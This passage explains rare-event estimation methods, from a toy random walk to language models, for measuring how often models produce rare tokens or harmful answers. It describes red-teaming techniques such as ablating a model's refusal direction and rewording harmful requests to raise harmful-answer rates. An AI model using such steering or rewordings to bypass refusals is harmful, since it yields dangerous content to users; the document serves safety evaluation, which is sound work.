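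With 1,000 runs of our walk, about 700 fall to 0 at once and never get above level 1. The algorithm must discard all of these tied runs together, which gives a first factor of about 0.3. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) proves that a correct version of the algorithm is unbiased for any score and any number of runs. In one of the paper's tests, the true probability was 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, but a version that replaced only one run at a time, even when several were tied, gave 1.4 × 10⁻¹², too low by a factor of almost 100. Any whole-number score, such as a harm rating from 1 to 10, will produce many ties.

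Copying has another drawback in systems more complex than our walk. The walk's future depends only on its current level, so starting every run of a stage from the same point loses nothing. In more complex systems, runs at the same level have different histories, and copies share the history of the run they came from. In one example with 20 runs, Bréhier and colleagues found that all the final runs descended from only two of the original runs. Such a sample contains much less information than 20 independent runs would.

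**Subset simulation.** Structural engineers use a related method, which Au and Beck proposed in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001). It multiplies the same conditional probabilities but generates new samples differently. We can write each run of the walk as a list of random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each step, where a number below 0.3 means a rise. To get a new run that reaches level 5, the tester takes an existing one that does, redraws a few of its numbers, and replays the walk. If the new run still reaches level 5, the tester keeps it. Otherwise, the tester counts the old run again. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that explore a distribution by making small random changes.

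Unlike ordinary splitting, subset simulation can change the beginning of a run as well as its continuation. But each sample resembles the previous one, so the tester needs more of them. *Subset sampling method*, a documentation page for the open-source uncertainty analysis library OpenTURNS, notes that the traditional way of making the changes becomes inefficient when there are many random inputs, which is why Au and Beck designed a modified version. The page also cites counterexamples showing that subset simulation does not converge to the true probability for certain shapes of the failure region.

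### The cross-entropy method

For the walk, swapping the two probabilities was an easy guess. When no good proposal is obvious, the cross-entropy method learns one from samples. De Boer and colleagues trace it to a 1997 algorithm by Rubinstein, which looked for the proposal that gives the estimate the smallest variance. Rubinstein soon replaced this goal with one that is easier to calculate, and found that the new method could also solve optimization problems.

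The tester first chooses a family of proposals. For our walk, let Q_v be the walk that rises with probability v at every level. The goal is to find the v that brings Q_v as close as possible to the zero-variance proposal Q*. The method measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler distance, also called the cross-entropy:

D(Q*, Q_v) = Σ Q*(x) ln Q*(x) − Σ Q*(x) ln Q_v(x)

The first sum doesn't depend on v, so minimizing the distance means maximizing Σ Q*(x) ln Q_v(x). Substituting Q*(x) = f(x)P(x)/p and dropping the constant factor 1/p turns this into a quantity that the tester can estimate from samples:

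maximize E[f(X) ln Q_v(X)], where X is a run of the original system

If a run has U rises and D falls, then ln Q_v(x) = U ln v + D ln(1 − v). Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives

v = E[f(X) U] / E[f(X) (U + D)]

The best v is the fraction of all steps in the failing runs that are rises. If the samples come from a proposal instead of the original system, the tester multiplies each run's counts by its weight, and the formula becomes v = Σ w U / Σ w (U + D), with both sums taken over the failing runs.

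Failing runs of our walk average 31.375 rises in 43.75 steps, so the method learns v = 0.717. This is slightly above 0.7 because v is an average over all steps, and failing runs are more likely to rise near the bottom. They always rise from level 1 and rise from level 2 with probability 0.79, while at higher levels the probability is close to 0.7.

The value with the smallest variance is about 0.709, which would need about 72 runs for a 10% relative error. The cross-entropy value is easier to calculate and needs only slightly more runs, about 75, the same as the simple swap. According to Homem-de-Mello and Rubinstein, the two values tend to coincide as events become rarer. In our walk, moving the failure level from 20 to 100 lowers the cross-entropy value to 0.703.

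The update needs failing runs, but the original walk almost never produces any, so the method works toward the failure in rounds. In each round, the tester draws a sample from the current proposal, ranks the runs by score, and treats the top-scoring ones (typically the top 1% to 10%) as failures. The tester then applies the update formula to these runs, with their weights, to get the next proposal. When the score cutoff for the top runs reaches the real failure level, the tester draws a new sample from the final proposal and makes an ordinary importance-sampling estimate.

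Suppose the tester keeps the top tenth of runs and counts steps only until a run first reaches the threshold. About 11% of ordinary runs reach level 3, so the first threshold is 3. In these runs, 89.5% of the counted steps are rises, so the first update gives v = 0.895. With that proposal, 88% of runs reach level 20. If the averages were exact, the second update would give v = 0.717, but with a sample of 1,000 runs the value would probably be too high. Failing runs drawn with v = 0.895 have only 2.4 falls on average, compared with 12.4 for failing runs in the original walk, so the sample would contain few of the runs that matter most. The tester should repeat the update at level 20 until v settles.

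De Boer and colleagues demonstrate the method on a small network of five links with random lengths. They estimate the probability that the shortest path through it exceeds a given length. Five rounds of 1,000 samples and a final sample of 100,000 gave an estimate of 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 3%. This took about 3 seconds on a computer of the time, while direct sampling took more than an hour and a half to reach the same accuracy. The method also identified which links mattered. It raised the average length of the first link from 0.25 to 1.69 but hardly changed that of the third, from 0.10 to 0.13.

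### A second, sudden route to failure

All the methods have worked well so far, but the walk has only one route to failure, and the level tracks it perfectly. We now add a second route, sudden failure. At every step, whatever the level, the run has a 4 × 10⁻⁸ chance of failing immediately.

An ordinary run lasts 2.5 steps on average, so the new sudden route adds 2.5 × 4 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁷ to the failure probability. The true probability rises from 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, and the sudden route now causes 63% of all failures. Suppose a tester who doesn't know about this route runs the same tests as before. The table shows how likely each test is to contain no sudden failures. The figure for the cross-entropy method is based on four learning rounds of 1,000 runs each.

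| Method | Runs | Steps simulated | Chance of seeing no sudden failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1.7 billion | 4.3 billion | practically zero |
| Importance sampling (swapped probabilities) | 75 | about 2,000 | 99.99% |
| Multilevel splitting | 51,000 partial runs | about 680,000 | 97% |
| Cross-entropy method | 4,000 to learn, then 75 | about 75,000 | 99.7% |

Direct sampling would produce about 170 sudden failures. The other tests usually produce none, and their estimate is then about 5.8 × 10⁻⁸, with a stated relative error of around 10%. That estimate is too low by a factor of 2.7, and nothing in the data indicates the error.

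This is under-coverage. Importance sampling is still unbiased here, because the proposal can produce sudden failures and weights them correctly. But it produces them no more often per step than the original system does. In the rare test where one occurs at the first step, it gets a weight of 1 and raises the estimate to 1/75, or more than 1%. These overestimates would balance the many underestimates when averaged over very many tests, but a single test will almost certainly give an underestimate. With this proposal, a true relative error of 10% would require about 280 million runs, not 75.

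The copies in splitting make the problem worse relative to the effort spent. Most sudden failures in the original system occur at levels 1 and 2, where ordinary runs spend most of their time, but splitting spends nearly all its steps at higher levels, which few real runs reach. The cross-entropy method learns only from the best-scoring runs, and these almost always climbed. The family of proposals could include the chance of sudden failure so that the method learns it too, but if no sudden failure appears in the sample, the update sets this chance to zero. De Boer and colleagues warn that a probability that reaches 0 often stays there, and they recommend moving only part of the way to each new value. A final proposal with zero chance of sudden failure would make the estimate truly biased, because some possible failures could never occur under it.

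The tests put only a very weak limit on the probability of the sudden route. If the chance of a sudden failure is the same at every level, 680,000 steps without one give a 95% upper bound of about 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ per step, by the rule of three. Over 2.5 steps, that is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per run, almost 200 times the test's estimate of the failure probability.

### Evidence of under-coverage in other systems

Arief and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in an even simpler system. A number X has a standard normal distribution, and a failure occurs if X is above γ or below −kγ. The tester knows only about the upper region and samples from a normal distribution centered on γ. With γ = 5 and k = 0.9, the true failure probability is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, and over 90% of it comes from the lower region. The estimate settles at 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, about 13 times too low. Each sample has only about a 10⁻²¹ chance of landing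 in the lower region, so the measured error stays small. They say the cross-entropy method has the same weakness if its family of proposals is too simple or its learning stops too early. They also note that no one has proved that the versions of splitting that use Markov chain Monte Carlo are efficient.

Splitting can also miss a route that its score does cover, if the score favors another. Bréhier and colleagues simulated a particle that can cross between two valleys by an upper or a lower channel. In one setting, the upper channel accounted for about 70% of the crossing probability. When they used the particle's horizontal position as the score, 98% of the tests that gave a nonzero estimate found only the lower channel, with an average estimate of 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Fewer than one in a thousand found only the upper channel, and their estimates averaged 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, about 4,000 times as much. The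 overall average was correct within its wide margin of error, but only after two million tests of 100 runs each. Using the distance from the starting point as the score divided the tests about evenly between the channels and gave much steadier estimates.

Sometimes the stated error does show that an estimate is unreliable. Glasserman and colleagues studied two queues in a row and estimated the chance that the second would overflow, using its length as the score. When the first queue was the bottleneck, the second usually overflowed because the first filled up and then drained into it. The score didn't include the first queue's length, so the method copied the wrong runs. For the rarest event they tried, the estimate was 40 times too low, but its relative error was 188%, high enough that any tester would have distrusted it.

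Bréhier and colleagues recommend repeating the test with different scores. Because the method is unbiased for every score, the confidence intervals should overlap, and if they don't, the tester needs more runs. In one very rare case, even six million tests were not enough. This check would have exposed the problem of the two channels, but it would not reveal the sudden route in our walk, because any score based on the level would miss that route in the same way and the results would agree.

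Once the tester knows about the sudden route, it is easy to sample. The tester can draw half the runs from the swapped walk and half from the original walk with the sudden chance raised to 5% per step. If each run is weighted by its probability under this mixture, fewer than 800 runs give a true relative error of 10%. Arief and colleagues recommend this approach in general, with one mixture component for each separate region of failure, centered on the most likely failure there. But *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) points out that finding all these regions can take too much computation when a system has many random inputs. The error from missing a region is proportional to that region's probability. If the sudden chance in our walk were 10⁻¹⁰ per step, ignoring it would change the answer by less than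 half a percent, but a tester cannot know the probability of a region they have not found.

Arief and colleagues propose a way to avoid this problem for some systems. They train a neural network to draw a boundary around the whole failure region, then estimate the probability of everything inside it. The boundary may also enclose some safe cases, which makes the estimate too high, but it does not leave out any part of the failure region. This guarantee holds only if every input more extreme than a failing one also fails. The sudden route violates that condition, because one run can fail at level 1 while another reaches level 19 and ends safely.

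## Rare tokens from small transformers, and how estimates are scored

Nobody can calculate a language model's failure probability exactly, as we did for the random walk. But if the model is small and the event is simple, researchers can measure the probability by brute force, then check how close a method that uses less compute comes to it. Wu and Hilton (2024), at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, did this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They asked how often a random input makes a small transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) output one particular token.

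In this setting, the model outputs only one token. It computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary and outputs the token with the highest logit. All the randomness therefore comes from the input, so the input distribution takes the place of the user model.

Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, English words in random order, and "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by random capital letters and punctuation. In all eight, the token at each position is independent of the others. The three models have one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. To get the reference values, Wu and Hilton ran the models on 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution and counted how often the models output each token. For each setting, they then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹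 and 10⁻⁵.

Each method could use roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs. In that many direct samples, a target with probability 10⁻⁵ would appear 0.66 times on average, and one with probability 10⁻⁷ would almost never appear.

### Searching for inputs

Two of the methods use importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the positions independent but changes the probability of each token x at each position i:

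Q_i(x) ∝ P_i(x) × exp(s_i(x)/T)

Here P_i is the original distribution and s_i(x) is a gradient-based estimate of how much putting token x at position i raises the target's logit. The constant T controls how far the proposal moves from the original distribution. If one token's score exceeds another's by 2.3 × T, its probability rises tenfold relative to the other's.

Scoring tokens one at a time fails when the target's logit depends on a combination of tokens, for instance when it is high only if the last two tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) therefore scores the whole input, using the distribution Q(x) ∝ P(x) × exp(M_t(x)/T), where M_t(x) is the target's logit. It can't draw from Q directly, so it takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change so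 that the walk visits inputs in proportion to Q.

### Extrapolating from activations

The other two methods don't need to find an input that produces the target. The model computes its logits from its final activation, a list of 512 numbers that fully determines the output token. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records this activation for n random inputs and whitens the activations, which means rescaling them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated. It then finds the shortest vector in the rescaled space that would make the model output the target, and splits each activation into a part along that vector, a, and a remainder, b.

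QLD treats a and b as independent, so it can pair the a from any input with the b from any input, giving n² combinations from n inputs. Its estimate is the fraction of these combinations that would produce the target. With 65,536 inputs there are 4.3 billion combinations, as many as there were brute-force runs. Sorting the a parts avoids having to check each combination separately.

Whitening makes a and b uncorrelated, but not necessarily independent. Suppose a and b are large in the same inputs, one in every 10,000, with independent random signs, and the target appears when both are large and positive. The random signs keep a and b uncorrelated. The true probability is one in 40,000, but QLD would estimate (1/20,000)², or one in 400 million. If a and b were each large just as often but never in the same input, the true probability would be zero, and QLD would still estimate one in 400 million.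 Taking more samples would not correct either error.

A simpler baseline, Gaussian Logit Difference, fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit and calculates the chance that the gap closes.

### Estimates of zero

Importance sampling gives a positive estimate only if at least one sampled input produces the target. For the rarest tokens, ITGIS and MHIS often find no such input and return exactly zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) calls this zero-estimate collapse. The sudden route in the random walk has the same problem.

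Collapse also makes the estimates hard to score. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, then

loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

The loss is zero for a correct estimate and depends only on the ratio between the estimate p̂ and the true probability, so tokens of very different rarity count equally. But it is infinite when p̂ is zero. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b before scoring it, choosing a, b and c to minimize the loss. The constant b turns zeros into positive numbers. Choosing the constants required true probabilities. For each token, Wu and Hilton used only those of the other tokens, but someone testing a real system wouldn't have any.

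After this correction, both importance-sampling methods scored better than QLD, and QLD scored better than the Gaussian baseline. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. The Gaussian baseline scored only slightly better than the best constant guess. Direct sampling would score the same as that guess, because its estimates would all be zero and the correction would turn them into a constant.

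Wu and Hilton nevertheless prefer the activation methods as a direction for research. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code designed to be irreversible. Finding an input with a given hash is computationally infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy if we treat the output as random. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) extend the activation approach by tracking the statistics of activations from layer to layer without running any inputs. The method's advantage over sampling grows as the event gets rarer. So far they have applied it only to simple networks with random weights, not to trained transformers.

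### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu's own method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), resembles subset simulation but samples activations instead of complete runs. Like QLD, it first records and whitens the activations from 65,536 random inputs. It then fits a prior, an explicit formula for how probable each activation is. Parulekar and Liu treat the 512 coordinates as independent and give each one a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution. The score is the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the model outputs the target when the score is above 0.

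The algorithm starts with 2,000 of the recorded activations, discards the 60% with the lowest scores and multiplies its probability estimate by 0.4. It copies survivors until there are 2,000 again. It then proposes 900 small random moves for each copy, with a pull toward activations that are more probable under the prior. It rejects any move that takes the score below the current cutoff, and accepts or rejects the rest by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which keeps the sample consistent with the prior. Then it sets a new cutoff and repeats. Reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds, since 0.4²³ is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

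Even if every step works perfectly, the result is the target's probability under the prior, which may differ greatly from its probability under the real inputs. The chance that one coordinate exceeds 6 is about 10⁻⁹ under a standard normal distribution but about 9 × 10⁻⁴ under the Student-t distribution used here. The choice of tail can therefore change an estimate by orders of magnitude, and 65,536 recorded activations contain little information about tails that far out.

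Parulekar and Liu tested this on the two-layer model, using 12 target tokens for each of three input distributions, and counted how often the estimate was at least a thousand times too low. For hexadecimal inputs, a very heavy-tailed prior (three degrees of freedom) gave no estimates that low, compared with 8% of tokens for the default prior, 50% for ten degrees of freedom and 92% for a normal prior. The choice of prior made little difference for the other two distributions. The 8% also fell to zero with a prior that allowed several coordinates to be extreme together, so those underestimates were partly due to assuming that coordinates are independent.

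Repeating the test would not have revealed these errors. When Parulekar and Liu ran the method five times on the same token, the results typically varied by a factor of less than 1.3. Across tokens, the errors varied by a factor of about 5 to over 1,000, depending on the setting. An extreme activation found by the algorithm also may not correspond to any actual input.

GA-AMLS also requires a lot of computation. One estimate on the two-layer model took 408 seconds, compared with 72 for ITGIS and 1.3 for QLD. By Parulekar and Liu's counts, it used about 116 times as many arithmetic operations as an ITGIS estimate. If an ITGIS estimate uses the full 65,536 model runs, the same computation would allow about 7.6 million ordinary runs. A token with probability 10⁻⁶ would appear in them seven or eight times, enough for direct sampling to estimate its probability with a relative error of about 36%.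 GA-AMLS is therefore worth the extra computation only for rarer tokens.

### A loss that stays finite

To compare methods without correcting their zeros, Parulekar and Liu define the Shifted-Power Bregman loss:

loss = p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt, integrated from t = p to t = p̂

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The factor p^(α−2) keeps the loss for an error of a given ratio about the same however rare the event is. The parameter α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. It penalizes both equally at α = 1.5 and underestimates more above 1.5. At α = 2 with ε = 0, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss. For any α, testers minimize their expected loss by reporting their honest best estimate.

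Suppose the true probability is 10⁻⁷ and write r for the ratio p̂/p. With ε small enough to ignore, the integral gives

- for α = 1.5: loss = 2(√r + 1/√r − 2)
- for α = 2: loss = 1/r + ln r − 1

If the true probability is 10⁻⁷, an estimate of 10⁻⁸ has r = 0.1 and an estimate of 10⁻⁶ has r = 10. At α = 1.5, the loss for both is 2 × (3.16 + 0.32 − 2) = 2.96. At α = 2, the loss is 10 − 2.30 − 1 = 6.70 for the underestimate and 0.1 + 2.30 − 1 = 1.40 for the overestimate, so the loss for being ten times too low is nearly five times the loss for being ten times too high. With the values of ε that Parulekar and Liu use, an estimate of exactly zero has a loss of about 334 at α = 1.5 and about 303,000 at α = 2.

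The more familiar squared relative error has the opposite bias. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that it is 81 for an estimate ten times too high and 9,801 for one a hundred times too high, but at most 1 for any underestimate, including zero. They prefer to repeat the test many times and report the error, in orders of magnitude, that 95% of the estimates stay within. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error, so a method that returns zero more than 5% of the time fails.

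### How the ranking reverses

Parulekar and Liu scored all the methods except the Gaussian baseline on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. The table gives the average loss over the eight input distributions; lower is better.

| α | Model | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 layer | 225 | 456 | 67.3 | 17.3 |
| 1.5 | 2 layers | 443 | 453 | 53.7 | 50.8 |
| 1.5 | 4 layers | 707 | 380 | 47.0 | 27.6 |
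| 2 | 1 layer | 83,800 | 312,000 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 layers | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 2 | 4 layers | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

When the loss penalizes both kinds of error equally, GA-AMLS has the lowest loss, though it nearly ties with QLD on the two-layer model. When the loss penalizes underestimates more, QLD has the lowest loss on every model. Its estimates are usually too high, especially for the rarest tokens, so it seldom incurs the larger penalty. GA-AMLS is closer to the true probability on average but is sometimes far too low. Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 for comparing methods and values from 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk. Someone deciding whether to release a model would therefore choose QLD. However, an estimate that is reliably too high for these tokens is not a calibrated upper bound.

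Wu and Hilton's own ranking also changes without the correction, with QLD scoring far better than both importance-sampling methods. Part of the improvement may come from a bug that Parulekar and Liu fixed in the public QLD code, but most of the gap comes from the penalty for zeros, which depends on the choice of ε.

The absolute scores are poor. The best loss in the upper half of the table, 17.3 at α = 1.5, equals the loss for a single estimate that is wrong by a factor of about 110. All the targets have probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, so a tester who ignored the model and always answered 10⁻⁷ would never be off by more than a factor of 100, and would score at most 16.2. At α = 2, always answering 10⁻⁶ would score at most 6.7. Both scores are better than any average in the table at the same α. Such a tester would have to know the range in advance, and a few very bad misses dominate the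 averages (on one distribution GA-AMLS scored 6.2). Even so, none of the four methods could be relied on to estimate a probability to within a factor of 100.

Errors in the reference values are too small to explain this. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its reference value has a relative error of 48%, far less than a factor of 100. But these errors do affect close comparisons between methods. When Parulekar and Liu left out tokens that appeared fewer than 20 times, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model at α = 1.5. GA-AMLS's advantage is clearest for tokens with probabilities between about 1 × 10⁻⁸ and 5 × 10⁻⁸, where its average loss was 12 to 21 and QLD's was 45 to 73. For tokens above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, QLD did better on the two larger models.

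### From one token to a conversation

A developer worried about a single token could block it with a filter, as the Alignment Research Center acknowledges. The failures that matter involve long stretches of text or a series of actions. ITGIS also works only if the tokens in a message are independent of each other, which they aren't in real messages.

The activation methods depend even more on the event being a single token, because the tester can calculate from any final activation whether the model outputs the target token. A hundred-turn conversation contains thousands of tokens, each with its own final activation, and no formula converts one of these activations into the judge's verdict on the whole conversation.

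The benchmark also leaves out the chance involved in writing a reply. Later experiments let the output vary. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) studies complete texts from small models trained on children's stories. Yang and colleagues fix the input and estimate the chance that a rare token appears anywhere in an output of up to 50 tokens. They get reference values as low as 10⁻⁹ without billions of runs by adding up the probability the model gives the token at each step, whether or not the token appears. The relative errors of these values are only about 1% for the rarest events. The calculation also relies on the event being a particular token, and there is no equivalent for a harmful answer that a model can word in countless ways.

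## Harmful answers to one request, sampled from an altered model

No single token marks an answer as harmful, so a tester has to generate whole answers and give each one to a judge. Angell and colleagues do this for one fixed request at a time, so all the randomness comes from the model's sampling. Here p is the probability that the model's answer to that request is harmful.

The researchers first gave 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, to five small open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025. They used no jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around a model's refusals). For each request, they generated one answer by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and then 10,000 answers by ordinary random sampling. A language model fine-tuned as a judge graded every answer from 0 to 1, and a grade of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

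| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling also changed the ranking. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few answers per request, but less safe after about 1,000.

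Judge errors could explain part of the increase. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, then with 10,000 answers per request it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never failed. This judge probably errs less often, since for 82% of the requests it flagged none of Olmo-3-7B's 10,000 answers. But its error rate may differ for other models' answers.

### Weakening the model's refusals

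Importance sampling needs a proposal that gives harmful answers often but otherwise resembles the original model. Angell and colleagues make one from the model itself. Their method relies on earlier research which found that a model's refusals depend largely on a single direction in its activations. To find this direction, they average the activations over 128 harmful requests and subtract the average over 128 harmless ones. While the model writes, they then remove part of each activation h along that direction:

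new activation = h − λ (r · h) r

Here r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The model is unchanged at λ = 0, while setting λ = 1 removes the component along r entirely and makes the model refuse much less. A larger λ makes harmful answers more common but less like the harmful answers the original model would give, so the importance weights become more uneven.

Two more settings keep the proposal close to the original model. Mixing draws each token from a blend of the two models' distributions, with a share α from the original. Switching uses the altered model for only the first few tokens and the original for the rest, so every token after the switch has a weight of exactly 1.

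Switching works well when the opening words decide whether the model refuses. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3.1-8B refuses to help make a fake ID in an answer that begins "I can't provide", and complies in one that begins "I can provide". Suppose a model opens with "I can't" 99.9% of the time and "I can" 0.1% of the time, and that a tenth of the "I can" answers are harmful. The probability of a harmful answer is then 10⁻⁴. If the altered model uses each opening half the time, 5% of its answers are harmful, and each harmful answer has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Estimating the probability with a 10% relative error then takes about 1,900 answers, compared with about a million from the original model.

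In the same example, this proposal could miss some harmful answers. Suppose the model also has a 10⁻⁴ chance of opening with a refusal and then giving the harmful instructions anyway. The proposal halves that chance, so 1,000 answers would contain 0.05 of these on average. In most tests, none would appear, and the estimate would be half the true probability.

To choose λ, α and the switching point, Angell and colleagues generate answers to a tenth of the requests, picking the settings at random from a grid each time. They weight the harmful answers and choose the settings that make those answers most probable. This is the cross-entropy objective from the random walk, but they use it once to pick from a grid instead of in repeated rounds. They then use the same settings for all the requests. On every model, these settings gave a lower error than the other steering strengths they tried, but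 the choice can only reflect the kinds of harmful answer that appear in the trial.

### How far the test reaches

Most estimates based on 1,000 answers per request from the proposal were close to those based on 10,000 ordinary answers. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and about 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues also measured sycophancy and hallucination on harmless but leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of the fictional Pacific Tree Octopus. Importance sampling did at least as well as direct sampling throughout, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two behaviors.

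The saving is measured in samples and doesn't account for the method's extra computation. To calculate a weight, the tester needs the probability of the answer under both models, and choosing the settings takes further sampling. The method also requires access to the model's activations, so outside testers can't use it on a model they can reach only through a chat window.

The reference values are too imprecise to test the method on much rarer failures. If the true probability is 10⁻⁴, a sample of 10,000 answers contains one harmful answer on average and none 37% of the time. Even with ten harmful answers, which give an estimate of 10⁻³, the 95% interval runs from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. Angell and colleagues also bias the comparison by leaving out requests whose reference value is zero. A request with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer in the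 reference sample. If it does, its reference value is at least 10⁻⁴, which is at least ten times too high. Otherwise, the request is left out. The experiment therefore supports the method down to about 10⁻⁴ but is not evidence that it works at 10⁻⁶.

A proposal can also fit one definition of harm too closely. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) used a proposal to estimate the probability that a small model writes a toxic story. The estimate was within about 3% of the reference for the definition of toxicity used to build the proposal. When they lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples, the estimate was only 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, compared with a true probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, because the proposal had produced too few of the milder stories.

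### The same request in other words

Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. (It refused to reword the other four, which concerned biosecurity.) The rewordings often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.28 with the most harmful of the 25 rewordings. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³.

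The largest jumps are uncertain. Direct sampling could not confirm a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², and a proposal that misses the most likely way of reaching a harmful answer could produce an estimate that low by mistake. Picking the highest of 25 estimates also favors those that are too high by chance. But direct sampling confirms that wording matters a great deal. When the researchers sampled 100 ordinary answers to each of 100 requests, using the worst rewording raised the share of requests with at least one harmful answer from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

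An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from users, who phrase requests differently. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer to the question about gender was 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 1.4 × 10⁻³ with the worst rewording. If users were equally likely to use each of the 25 rewordings, the average probability would be at least 1.4 × 10⁻³/25 = 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, or 400 times the original estimate. A user model that produced only the original wording would miss nearly all of that risk, even if the importance sampling were accurate.

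Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast how risky the worst of many new requests would be. If a share s of requests has a risk above some threshold, the chance that n new requests include at least one such request is 1 − (1 − s)^n. They measured s on 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and found that the formula made accurate forecasts for the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. Forecasts for requests on new subjects could be much worse.

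### Training the proposal

Steering requires examples of the behavior, and choosing the settings requires some actual failures, but a tester may have none if failures are very rare. Iterative Unalignment, the method that Yang and colleagues published in September 2026, avoids this problem by training the proposal. It copies the original model and changes the copy's parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Because the same parameters determine every next-token distribution, one change can shift a whole answer in a coordinated way.

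Yang and colleagues split the error of an importance-sampling estimate into two parts:

(relative error)² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here r is the share of the proposal's samples that fail, and χ² is the variance of the failing samples' weights divided by the square of their mean, which measures how uneven those weights are. For the random walk with swapped probabilities, r was 4/7 and every failing run had the same weight, so χ² was 0 and the formula again gives 0.75/N.

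Training tries to increase r without letting χ² grow too much. In each of 300 rounds, the current proposal writes 128 texts, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to increase

surrogate − λ × distance from the original model

Here λ is the strength of a penalty, not of steering. The surrogate is a smooth stand-in for the failure event. If the event is the appearance of a particular token, the surrogate is the logarithm of that token's probability, averaged over positions. This gives a direction for adjusting the parameters even when the token never appears. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, summed over the text. The algorithm raises λ when the weights become too uneven and lowers it when they are even enough. After training, fresh samples from the proposal give the estimate.

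Yang and colleagues tested this on 319 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most were the single-token events described earlier, with reference probabilities down to 10⁻⁹. On 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, 128 samples per estimate gave an average 95th-percentile error of about 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 15. For a true probability of 10⁻⁸, 95% of estimates would fall between about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. This range is wide, but direct sampling with 128 texts would almost always give an estimate of zero.

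Training uses 38,400 texts for each event, in addition to the 128 samples. For ten-token texts, training takes 213 seconds on one graphics processor, long enough to generate about 46,000 ordinary texts. Even with training included, the method needed on average over 800 times less computation than direct sampling for single-token GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. For ten-token texts, the method took about 4 minutes to get within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of tests, compared with nearly five days for direct sampling. For fifty-token texts, it took 37 minutes, compared with 25 days.

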